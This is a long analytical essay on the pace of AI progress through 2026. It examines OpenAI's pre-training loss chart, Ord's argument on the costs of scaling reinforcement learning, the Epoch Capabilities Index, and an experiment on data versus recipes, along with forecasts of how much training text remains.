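If the chart doesn't correct for the change of tokenizer, it understates the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, and the flat stretch may have been slightly less flat than it looks. The same error could not produce the fall in 2026, which started well over a year after the change. A tokenizer could explain that fall only if OpenAI had changed it again, in the opposite direction.

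Any comparison across tokenizers has this problem. Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* proposes a normalized score that controls for it. Meta's Llama Scout did substantially worse on that score than models with far fewer active parameters, so a larger model does not automatically score better. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI work, suggests a simpler unit, bits per byte. The tester adds up the bits the model needs for the whole text and divides by the text's length in bytes, which is the same for every tokenizer. In the example, both models need 1,313 bits for the file, so they get the same score.

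The test set is also small, as OpenAI admits according to thezvi. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference as large as 0.15, though. All the models predict the same text, so an unusually hard file raises every model's loss. If two models' losses on a single token typically differ by about 1, a test of 100,000 tokens would measure the average difference to within about 0.003. The real error is larger because neighboring tokens are not independent, but it would have to be many times larger than 0.003 to matter here. A small test set may also represent only a few projects and one company's habits.

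A more serious objection is that the loss was measured on code. Training on more code usually improves a model's predictions on code, even if the model gets no better at anything else. Raschka gives the share of code in the training mix as an example of the unglamorous work that may still bring gains. If OpenAI raised that share for its 2026 models, as a company that sells coding agents might, then the curve exaggerates the general improvement. Pachocki acknowledges that the choice of dataset can mislead, but thinks comparing old and new models on general text would still be informative.

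A fixed snapshot can also favor newer models for a reason that has little to do with ability. Code written in 2026 uses libraries that did not exist in 2023, and a model trained on older text cannot know their names. Some outsiders suspect that GPT-4o and the early versions of GPT-5 shared one aging base model. If so, loss would stay flat across those releases and then drop sharply with the first base model trained on newer text, which matches the shape of the curve. How much of the drop this could explain depends on the age of the snapshot and how much of it consists of such names.

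### Microsoft's result on the same test

Microsoft provided a partial check by running its own base model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's test set with OpenAI's permission. The model got a loss of 0.819, or a typical probability of 44%. In a statement that thezvi quotes, Suleyman said this was roughly similar to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, and that the numbers are directly comparable because the two companies use the same tokenizer. He called the access to OpenAI's test a special case, and PYMNTS reports him saying that different laboratories' scores are generally not directly comparable.

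Microsoft's result is evidence against the possibility that OpenAI's newer models scored well because they had become familiar with OpenAI's own code, through other files from the same codebase or older versions of the test files. Microsoft presumably did not train on OpenAI's internal code, and its model still reached the low 0.8s, so a developer can get well below GPT-4.5's 0.876 by pre-training a better model in the ordinary way. The result does not rule out the other explanations, since Microsoft's model presumably also had fresh text and plenty of code. It also does not cover losses below 0.8, where OpenAI places the most striking abilities.

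Soon after OpenAI published its post, Hindustan Times wrote that figures from other laboratories were not available. Anthropic, like Microsoft, has since published its own loss record. Anthropic's numbers come from a different test than OpenAI's, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two records but not their levels.

### How much of the fall came from compute

Raschka wished for a second chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much compute each gain took.

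The scaling law allows a rough check. The roughly tenfold increase in compute from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 took the score from about 0.91 to 0.876. For any assumed floor, these two points fix the exponent of the curve. The curve then gives the compute that a model would need to reach 0.76 if methods and data stayed the same:

| Assumed irreducible loss | Exponent that fits GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 | Compute needed for 0.76, as a multiple of GPT-4's |
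|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.017 | about 54,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.025 | about 83,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.050 | about 490,000 |

All of these figures are impossible. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which Epoch's Josh You did not expect before 2027, would use about 45 times GPT-4's compute. The figures are also uncertain, because they rest on a small difference between two approximate scores and depend heavily on the tokenizer. If the new tokenizer split the test code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4.5's real gain was larger than it looks, and the first row drops from 54,000 to about 390, which is still far more than 45.

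OpenAI therefore did not get to 0.76 just by repeating GPT-4.5's recipe on a larger scale. Either its methods and training text improved a lot, or GPT-4.5 got much less out of its compute than it should have, or both. The first explanation would agree with Jared Kaplan's statement that better algorithms have improved Anthropic's models more than bigger runs have. It is also compatible with OpenAI's own explanation, which credits both research and compute without saying how much each contributed.

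Extrapolating the 2026 curve also requires an assumption about the unknown floor, and there is very little evidence to base it on. If the floor for OpenAI's code is 0.6, a model at 0.76 has already removed about half of the reducible loss that GPT-4 still had, and reaching 0.68 to 0.70 would remove another fifth to a quarter of it. If the floor is 0.3, reaching that range would be only a modest further step.

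Transformer argued in October 2025 that the growth of pre-training had only paused, because chips were scarce and post-training offered cheap gains. It considered both conditions temporary. It quoted Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, who had written that "pre-training isn't dead". The magazine correctly forecast that gains would return, but it is less clear that they returned for the reason it gave. It expected much larger runs to resume, whereas the gains seem to owe a lot to better methods.

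### Whether a lower score means a more capable model

Pachocki believes that progress on perplexity is the main way surprising new abilities arise. Raschka finds it fascinating how well perplexity still tracks performance in practice, although it measures prediction rather than success at tasks. thezvi accepts that log-perplexity fell as mathematics improved, but not that this shows one caused the other, because everything about these models improves over time. He asks how much of the gain in ability shows up in perplexity at all.

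The flat years are the best evidence for his doubt. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, o1 scored 142.67 in December 2024 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, while the loss curve hardly moved. Epoch also finds that leading models without reasoning training gained about 6 points a year, though that figure includes other developers' models. Over those years, the loss series would have been a bad guide to what OpenAI's products could do, mainly because pre-training loss does not reflect the gains from reasoning.

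Pachocki could argue that the base model limits what post-training can achieve, and that the mathematical results came only after the base model improved. Testing this would require giving an old and a new base model the same post-training and the same open problems. OpenAI also improved its post-training for more than a year before the model at about 0.76, so that model's success doesn't show which improvement was responsible.

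*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows analytically that perplexity does not always favor the more accurate of two models. If a model becomes more confident without becoming correspondingly more accurate, its perplexity can get worse. A less accurate model can also have lower perplexity. Suppose one model always gives the correct answer a probability of 0.40 and every alternative less, so its first choice is always right. Its log-perplexity is 0.92. Another model gives the correct answer 0.99 in four cases out of five, and in the fifth gives it 0.30 and a wrong answer 0.60. Its log-perplexity is only 0.25, but its first choice is wrong 20% of the time.

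Google DeepMind researchers have said that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS. Over a large body of text, the better predictor is usually right more often. But when two models' scores differ by only a few hundredths, the one with the lower score may not make fewer mistakes.

### The Stanford report that said scaling was reaching its limits

Twelve days before OpenAI's post, a panel of experts reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Their report, published on November 10, 2026, is the third from the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project that assesses the field every five years. Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the panel of 12, which included the computer scientists Peter Norvig and Sara Hooker. The first takeaway listed in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) is that scaling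 drove the main advances of the past five years but is now "running into data and compute constraints". The panel sees the frontier moving toward reasoning and toward compute used at inference.

According to Constantin (2026) in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, the panel's two reasons are that new, high-quality training data is running short and that compute for the leading models costs too much. The panel expects the next phase to depend on smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason. Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at about $5 million in 2021 and the cost of training one at close to $500 million in 2026.

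That is a hundredfold rise in five years, or about 2.5 times a year, which is a good reason to expect that spending cannot keep growing at the same rate forever. But the panel's conclusion also depends on what the money buys, which the cost figures don't measure. If each tenfold increase in spending still brings large gains, a company with enough revenue may keep paying for it. The two figures also may not cover the same things, since Infobae refers to developing a model in 2021 and to training one in 2026.

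The panel could not have used OpenAI's series, which was internal until after the report came out. The models of 2026 were clearly much better than those of 2025, but outsiders could not easily tell whether pre-training or post-training was responsible. The panel's view was reasonable on the public evidence, since GPT-4.5 had disappointed, GPT-5 had probably taken less compute, and reasoning had produced most of the visible gains. The panel also warned that its report "will be out of date by the time you read it" and, according to Infobae, admitted that its predecessors in 2021 had not foreseen ChatGPT.

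OpenAI's figures contradict the panel on one point, because base models started to improve quickly again in the year the panel described the frontier as moving away from them. The panel may well have been right about algorithms, since the arithmetic above suggests that better methods accounted for much of the improvement in 2026. The series offers almost no evidence about the supply of data. Loss on OpenAI's code could fall even if good text in general were scarce, particularly if OpenAI made up for the shortage by training on more code.

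## The o1 and o3 models: reasoning training in place of larger base models

OpenAI's o1, previewed in September 2024, started the move toward reasoning that the Stanford panel later described. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, rather than relying on a larger base model, and let the model reason at length before answering. Scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability rose quickly, from 129 for GPT-4o in November 2024 to 147 for o3 five months later, although o3's base model predicted OpenAI's code barely better than GPT-4's. Toby Ord has used OpenAI's charts to argue that this way of improving models soon becomes very expensive.

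### How the training works

Reinforcement learning makes whatever succeeded more likely to happen again. For a reasoning model it runs roughly like this:

1. The developer collects problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics questions with a known result or programming tasks with tests.
2. The model writes several attempts at each problem. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
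3. A program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the simplest version nothing grades the reasoning itself.
4. The training software compares each reward with the average for that problem.
5. It adjusts the parameters so that the tokens of above-average attempts become more probable and those of below-average attempts less probable.
6. The updated model writes new attempts, and the cycle repeats.

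If the model gets two of eight attempts at a problem right, the average reward is 0.25, so each correct attempt gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Developers therefore need a large supply of problems that the model can solve some of the time.

The model learns to reason for longer without being told to, because attempts in which it checks its work or tries a second method succeed more often, so training favors them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published a chart of attempt length for its R1 model. Ord reads it as showing growth from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over about 8,000 rounds of training.

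Early reinforcement learning runs used little compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) puts the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero at 100,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or 3.75% of the model's pre-training compute. But a reward gives one right-or-wrong signal for thousands of tokens, while pre-training corrects the model at every token. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as pre-training.

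### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

Ord's *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, first published in October 2025, starts from two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. Both show accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, one against the compute used for reinforcement learning and the other against the compute used to reason about each question. OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but Ord reads both axes as logarithmic, each covering about a hundredfold range.

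On that reading, a hundred times as much reasoning raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, while a hundred times as much training raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. The training curve is half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 100 × 100, or 10,000 times the compute. This is roughly consistent with a chart from o3's launch, in which accuracy on another version of the test rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold range of training compute.

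Ord separates the two sources of gain by comparing models at the same number of reasoning tokens. Any advantage that remains comes directly from the training, and the rest of the gain comes from reasoning for longer. In the first reasoning models, the advantage at equal length was noticeable but small. Using about 30 times as many tokens added much more, though the models could use them well only because of their training.

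Later models show a similar trade-off between reinforcement learning and reasoning tokens. Ord estimates that o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and that o3 needs about three times as many as GPT-5 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond. He takes o3 to have had ten times o1's reinforcement learning, so a tenfold increase in training would have the same effect as a threefold increase in reasoning. The GPT-5 comparison fits if GPT-5 had ten times o3's reinforcement learning, but that figure is a guess.

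Comparing this with pre-training takes one more step. A new GPT generation used to mean a hundredfold increase in training compute, and estimates by Epoch and others suggest that a model needs about 1,000 times the inference compute to match that. Combining the two exchange rates gives:

| Way of using more compute | Multiple needed to go from 20% to 80% on AIME | Multiple needed for a gain the size of one GPT generation |
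|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | about 20× | 100× |
| Longer reasoning | 100× | 1,000× |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000× | 1,000,000× |

The 20× figure is calculated from the other figures and does not come from Ord. The right-hand column is the weakest part of the analysis because its values are the product of two rough estimates, and at this scale an error in either exponent produces a very large error in the result.

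### Why the cheap gains would run out

If the returns are so poor, it may seem odd that reinforcement learning worked so well. Ord's answer is that it started from almost nothing. Suppose it began at 1% of pre-training compute and grew tenfold each time:

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pre-training | Total training compute | Increase over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09× |
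| 1 | 2 | 1.8× |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5× |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2× |

Raising reinforcement learning compute tenfold, to a tenth of pre-training compute, is Ord's illustration of the move from o1 to o3. It adds 9% to total training compute and gives the same improvement as tripling the reasoning tokens, which would triple the cost of serving every user. But once reinforcement learning matches pre-training, the next tenfold step multiplies the total by 5.5, and each later step multiplies it by nearly ten. At the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025, xAI showed a chart suggesting that it had already reached this point, though the chart had no numbers. Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind, and that one more tenfold step beyond GPT-5 might be the last before total training compute rises steeply. A gain the size of a GPT generation would need a million times Grok 4's training compute.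 By his estimate, that means building five new data centers for every chip in xAI's existing one and using five years of the world's electricity.

Longer reasoning would then be the main remaining way to turn compute into performance. A developer can spread the cost of training over more users, but not the cost of producing each answer. Many people pay about $20 a month for an AI service, less than a dollar a day. If each answer took 1,000 times the compute, the same use would cost hundreds of dollars a day, but Ord sees room for perhaps a tenfold increase among ordinary consumers. Long reasoning also fills the context window, and Ord notes that the usual scaling curves stop well short of today's window limits.

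### Replies to Ord

Epoch's response, *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, accepts much of this, including that longer reasoning is often the more efficient choice for tasks a model can already solve. It objects that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the methods have probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. Both objections are reasonable. The main evidence is a few charts from one company, mostly for one kind of mathematics, with missing axis labels. AIME scores also cannot exceed 100%, so the straight trend in the middle of the curve must eventually flatten, and its slope depends partly on the test's mix of easy and hard questions.

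Ord had connected the poor returns to the small amount of information in each reward. A reader pointed out that a constant disadvantage, even a 10,000-fold one, moves the whole curve sideways without making it flatter. The curve flattens only if training becomes less efficient as it goes on, which could happen if attempts get longer. If their length grows in proportion to the number of rounds, total compute grows with the square of the rounds, so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times as many rounds. Ord agreed that information alone could not explain the slope and thought longer attempts might explain part of it.

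The reader guessed that matching a given multiple of pre-training compute takes that multiple raised to a power of 1.5 to 2 in reinforcement learning, whereas Ord's figures imply a power of 3. If the reader is right, a gain the size of a GPT generation would take 1,000 to 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute, not a million times. This is still far too much to buy soon, but developers could reduce the compute needed by limiting the length of attempts.

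Another objection is that accuracy eventually levels off however long a model reasons, and that further training raises this limit. GPT-4 would not match GPT-5 just by reasoning for longer. If Ord's exchange rate held everywhere, Grok 4's base model should match the finished model, which had perhaps 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, when allowed to reason 100 times longer. That is hard to believe. Ord replied that he agrees training makes longer reasoning productive, but that developers have to pay for both. The exchange rate is therefore useful only where extra reasoning still helps.

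Published experiments suggest that the returns depend heavily on the method. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, researchers could closely predict a run's final performance from its early stages, but different methods had different ceilings, and some that looked better on a small budget were worse on a large one. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) also reports a predictable power law, in mathematics, where larger models learned more efficiently but the advantage leveled off with size. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026), however, argues that no single law holds for arbitrary tasks. OpenAI's slope from 2024 is therefore a poor guide to the results of a different method in 2026, which could be better or worse.

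Loss and usefulness are also different quantities. The scaling law from pre-training describes how well a model predicts text, while Ord's charts show how many competition problems it solves. Ord makes this distinction himself, noting that if a developer kept adding nursery rhymes to a model trained on Wikipedia, its prediction error would keep falling with hardly any practical benefit. But a modest rise in a test score can be worth a lot if it allows a model to finish a job that people pay for. Some critics expect customers to pay much more per question as models take on longer tasks. Ord finds this more plausible for industrial uses such as coding than for consumers.

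Still, the base model seems to matter for what reinforcement learning can achieve. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes controlled experiments that varied the compute for both pre-training and reinforcement learning. A model's pre-training loss strongly predicted how often it solved a problem at the first attempt after reinforcement learning. OpenAI has not published a comparison of this kind for its own models. These small-scale results suggest that reinforcement learning adds to pre-training rather than replacing it.

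### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The third meaning of "slowdown" concerns what models can do. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the broadest attempt to put that on one scale. No single benchmark works from 2023 to 2026, so Epoch fits a model to the scores of many systems on many overlapping tests:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. With α = 1, a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit below it scores 27%, and a model two units above it scores 88%. The software fits C, D and α to all the scores at once. Epoch then rescales the capability values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

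| Release | Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 128.8 | 124.2 to 130.7 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 137.6 | 134.9 to 139.4 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | fixed |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 153.3 | 151.7 to 155.1 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
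| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

GPT-5.2 is 27 points above GPT-4, though its base model had about the same loss on OpenAI's code.

Epoch's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that progress sped up from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 after. It uses scores going back to December 2021, but Epoch warns that those from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch's later analysis, from September 2026, begins with GPT-4 and fits separate lines to the record-setting models with and without reasoning training. The slopes are 14 points a year for the 13 reasoning models and 6 for the 10 others.

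No model in Epoch's data through mid-August 2026 passed Claude Fable 5's score from June. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2*, a page that ranks that model against later ones, now lists the best score as 173. This is above the trend line, which doesn't reach 170 until the start of 2027, but within the 90% prediction interval for late November. OpenAI's base models had started to improve again by then, so reasoning training may explain only part of the gains.

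Popst, a commenter on the Alignment Forum, suspects that the acceleration is temporary because laboratories were scaling up expensive methods from very low starting points. A commenter on *METR time horizons* sees this pattern in the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, which stagnated after GPT-4, rose quickly while reinforcement learning was cheap, and returned to its earlier slope after o3. The ECI supports this weakly at best. The record rose at about 18 points a year from o1-mini, in September 2024, to o3, and at about 13 a year from o3 to Claude Fable 5. The uncertainty in the individual scores is large enough to explain the difference, and 13 is still about twice the rate for models without reasoning. We also can't tell from the later rate whether Ord is right about reinforcement learning, since laboratories were improving their methods, data and base models as well.

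### An index without a natural unit

A 10-point difference on the ECI has no fixed meaning outside the index. The S-shaped curve determines how much capability separates a score of 27% from one of 50%, and Epoch chose that curve because it is conventional and fits well. Another curve could fit the same results but stretch some parts of the scale more than others. That would hardly change the order of the models, but it could change the gaps between them, and any claim about the speed of progress depends on those gaps.

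The choice of tests is a more serious problem. Many benchmarks released after 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reinforcement learning trains. They also tend to separate models more sharply than older tests. If benchmark developers design tests to distinguish current models, part of the acceleration may come from the tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also describes growing doubts about how reliable benchmarks are.

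Epoch checked its result against other measures in *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an April 2026 report. Progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch suggests that reinforcement learning has not focused on such tasks, and adds that about one year of data from before reasoning models is too little to detect a change reliably. The WeirdML result would also fit the suspicion that newer tests exaggerate the gains.

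METR's latest assessment relies partly on the same kind of index. According to Globaia, METR used Anthropic's version of the ECI, including unreleased models, to estimate on November 5, 2026, that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR added that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. The evidence that models kept improving through the flat years of pre-training is strong, because it only has to show that GPT-5.2 is better than GPT-4. The claim that they improved twice as fast after 2024 depends on the scale used to measure improvement.

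### Where the compute goes now

Developers publish very little about how they divide compute between pre-training, reinforcement learning and serving users. The few available data points suggest that reinforcement learning's share rose quickly. Epoch estimated that, until September 2024, all post-training used about 1% as much compute as pre-training. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 3.75% as much, and xAI's unlabeled chart for Grok 4 suggests about equal amounts for the two. For OpenAI's current generation, *GPT-6 Astra* mentions large investments in both pre-training and reinforcement learning but doesn't give the proportion.

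Total spending is easier to estimate. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. At those rates, a company can afford a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning about every two years if reinforcement learning's share of spending stays constant. Under Ord's exchange rate, that would help only as much as tripling the number of reasoning tokens.

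Ord also calculates that a developer should scale reasoning a hundredfold for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, since a tenfold increase in reasoning is worth twice as much as the same increase in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning would then supply about a fifth of the gain. A reader objected that some skills can be learned only by practicing particular tasks, so developers may still give reinforcement learning most of their training compute.

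### The price of a fixed level of performance

Ord's argument about cost depends on how the price of reasoning changes, and that price has fallen very fast for any given level of performance. Epoch found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell about 40-fold a year. For other milestones the rate ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, but the fastest declines were recent and may not last. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an MIT study, reports a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold a year for leading models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

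At the MIT rates, the 30-fold increase in tokens that came with the first reasoning models would take about a year and a half to two years to offset. A thousandfold increase, the figure in Ord's comparison with a GPT generation, would take three to four years, or about six if efficiency improves only about threefold a year, as Ord assumes. Epoch therefore seems right, in its reply to Ord, that the cost of a particular ability does not stay high for long.

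Developers spend much of the saving on more reasoning, so the cost of using the best available model does not fall to the same extent. According to the MIT study, much of the recent progress on benchmarks required more costly models. In comparisons from September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5.1 on its general index at about 40% of the cost per task and with a third of the output tokens. On coding tasks, Astra at its highest setting cost $7.09 per task, about 15% more than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored 7 points higher.

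## An experiment on six years of training data, and the supply of text

OpenAI's base models improved in 2026 by much more than extra compute could explain, which points to better methods, better training text, or both. How much each contributed affects how long the gains can last, because developers can keep inventing methods but the supply of human writing is finite. In September 2026 Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, and Jerry Han published an experiment that tried to measure the two separately. They found that better text had saved about three times as much compute as better methods. However, their largest training runs used only about one two-millionth of the compute used to train GPT-4.

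### Seven recipes and seven bodies of text

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one openly published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text. A recipe covers the network's design, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. The oldest recipe is GPT-2's and the newest is that of OLMo-2, an open model. The oldest text collection is OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, comes from crawls of the whole web and was filtered with much more sophisticated methods.

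The researchers trained all 49 combinations once with 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. For the main results they used five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, with at least three runs for each point. At each budget they tried several model sizes and kept the one that best predicted unseen text from the collection it was trained on. By Hoffmann's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the largest budget is enough to train a model of about 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens.

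Log-perplexity could not settle the comparison, because a model does better on text that resembles its training text. Patel and Han instead scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. They expressed each gain as a saving in compute. If the 2019 text needs 12 units of compute to reach some score and the 2025 text needs one, the gain is twelvefold. At the largest budget they found:

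| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Gain over six years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Recipe only | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× |

The last row is smaller than the 44 (12.0 times 3.7) expected if the two gains were independent. Patel and Han call them mostly independent because a simple sum of a recipe effect and a text effect explains 88% of the variation in scores across the 49 combinations. But measured in compute, the gains overlap a lot. If both single gains start from the 2019 baseline, a developer who already had the 2025 text would have gained only about 1.25-fold from the newer recipe, and one who already had the recipe would have gained about fourfold from the text. Text gives the larger gain in either order, but 12 and 3.7 can't be read as shares of the total progress.

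Some of the results in between are odd. The Pile, a collection of 22 sources that include medical papers, code, legal opinions and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think little of this material helps with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, and that the Pile would do better than OpenWebText at larger scales because OpenWebText is so small. The GPT-NeoX recipe did worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget, though it had done better at the smaller ones. Patel and Han did only limited tuning of the learning rates, and say the recipe figures are less certain than their error bars suggest.

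### What a data limit would and would not mean

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) made the same claim a year earlier, but noted that newer designs and training procedures were starting to contribute more. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI also considers it possible that most of what people call algorithmic progress is better data. It suggests that a few changes may instead account for much of the gain because they help more as compute grows.

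If better text did drive most of the gains, they came largely from better selection, since most of the collections in the experiment are selections from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A developer can gain from finding the best tenth of the archive only once, so this source of progress should run down unless new text replaces it.

The experiment doesn't show that the same thing is happening at the leading laboratories. A small model has little room for what it learns, so each bad page displaces something useful, whereas a very large model can probably train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm. Much of the value of newer recipes is that they make enormous runs possible, for example by keeping training stable across thousands of chips, and almost none of that benefit shows up in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP. The result also depends on the benchmark, and one of code or mathematics might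 have favored the Pile.

The experiment also provides very little evidence about the quantity of text. Six billion tokens fit inside even the smallest collection, so the runs tested the quality of the text, not what happens when a developer runs out. A stall in pre-training would not stop progress altogether, since a large part of the recent gains came from reinforcement learning. The scarce input for reinforcement learning may be records of how people do particular jobs. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines that shortage, among others, and concludes that it would slow progress without stopping it.

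### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024) is the best-known forecast of when public text will run out. It starts from Google's index, estimated at about 250 billion pages. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that is roughly 440 trillion tokens. The full simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each number, gives 510 trillion, with a range from 130 to 2,100 trillion. Common Crawl alone holds about 130 trillion.

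Much of the web is junk or duplication, and they estimate that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it without significant loss. But a model can train on good text more than once, which they treat as making the stock three to five times as large. Keeping a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens and counting it four times gives their effective stock of about 400 trillion.

The largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that pace they would reach about 330 trillion in 2028, close to the effective stock of text. Villalobos and colleagues give 2028 as the median date for exhausting the stock, with a range from 2026 to 2032, and expect the run that does so to take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Developers who "overtrain", using more text per parameter than Hoffmann's rule recommends, would exhaust it about a year earlier.

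By late 2026 the first part of that range has passed, and there is no public sign that any developer has used up the stock. Combining the rule of six operations with 20 tokens per parameter gives the text that a run needs:

tokens = √(20/6 × training compute)

GPT-4.5, at an estimated 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would need about 29 trillion tokens, or about 65 trillion with five times as much text per parameter. Most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so they probably needed less text. If a run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes place in 2027 and the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year, they would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2029 or 2030, somewhat after the median forecast but well inside the range. This assumes that chips and power allow that growth.

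The forecast looks sound so far, but it concerns the total stock, and particular kinds of good text can run short much sooner. OpenAI's employees were already complaining about a lack of new text when they built Orion. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists non-English text, good code, mathematics and medicine as acutely scarce, and notes that web data grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially.

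### One model's needs

A model with 5 trillion parameters, the upper end of the estimate Kahn reported for GPT-4.5, needs 100 trillion tokens and about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train at 20 tokens per parameter. The table compares the 100 trillion tokens with the supply of text, using estimates by Villalobos and colleagues of how much remains after filtering.

| | Trillions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Needed at 20 tokens per parameter | 100 |
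| Needed if overtrained fivefold | 500 |
| Common Crawl after filtering | 13 to 52 |
| Indexed web after filtering | 51 to 204 |
| The same, counting repeated reading as 3 to 5 times the text | 153 to 1,020 |

Common Crawl is too small to meet even the lower requirement without repeating text. It is unclear whether the indexed web is large enough, and the overtrained version has to repeat text. No single company is likely to be able to collect the whole indexed web.

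Leading models often use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay, argues that this saves compute but requires more text, so the data limit could come sooner than a calculation for ordinary models suggests.

### Reading the same text more than once

Repeating text is the best-studied way around the limit. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that, as a rule of thumb, up to about four passes over the same text, or epochs, are nearly as good as new text, and that further passes help less. It also found that adding code lets a developer scale about twice as far.

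Chai and Xiong (2026) measured this more directly in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* They trained models of 23 to 361 million parameters on 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, repeating the text up to 16 times, and compared each with a model of the same size trained only on new text. A token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 new tokens. With eight passes, the average repeated token was worth about 0.65 new tokens at 300 tokens per parameter and nothing at 5. Repeated tokens fell to half the value of new ones after about four or five passes at 20 tokens per parameter and about ten at 300, so overtrained models can repeat their text more often.

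The cost of repetition, compared with the same amount of new text, followed a simple formula. For R passes over U different tokens with N parameters:

extra loss ≈ 0.0203 × ((R − 1) × N / U)^1.07 bits per byte

If the 5-trillion-parameter model reads 25 trillion tokens of filtered web text four times, the term in brackets is 3 × 5/25, or 0.6, and the extra loss is about 0.012 bits per byte. At 4 bytes per token, that adds about 0.033 to the log-perplexity, which is as much as OpenAI improved it between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. This is only a rough estimate of the penalty, because the test texts differ and the model is about 14,000 times larger than any in the grid. Repeating text would increase the loss, but it would be much better than training the model on too little text.

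A fixed supply of text still limits how large a model is worth building. With half a billion different tokens, the best predicted model had 164 million parameters and was trained on the text about five times. Beyond that, using more compute in any way made the predictions worse. The order of the text also matters. Chai and Xiong found that repeating one portion many times before moving to the next did far more damage than spreading the repeats out.

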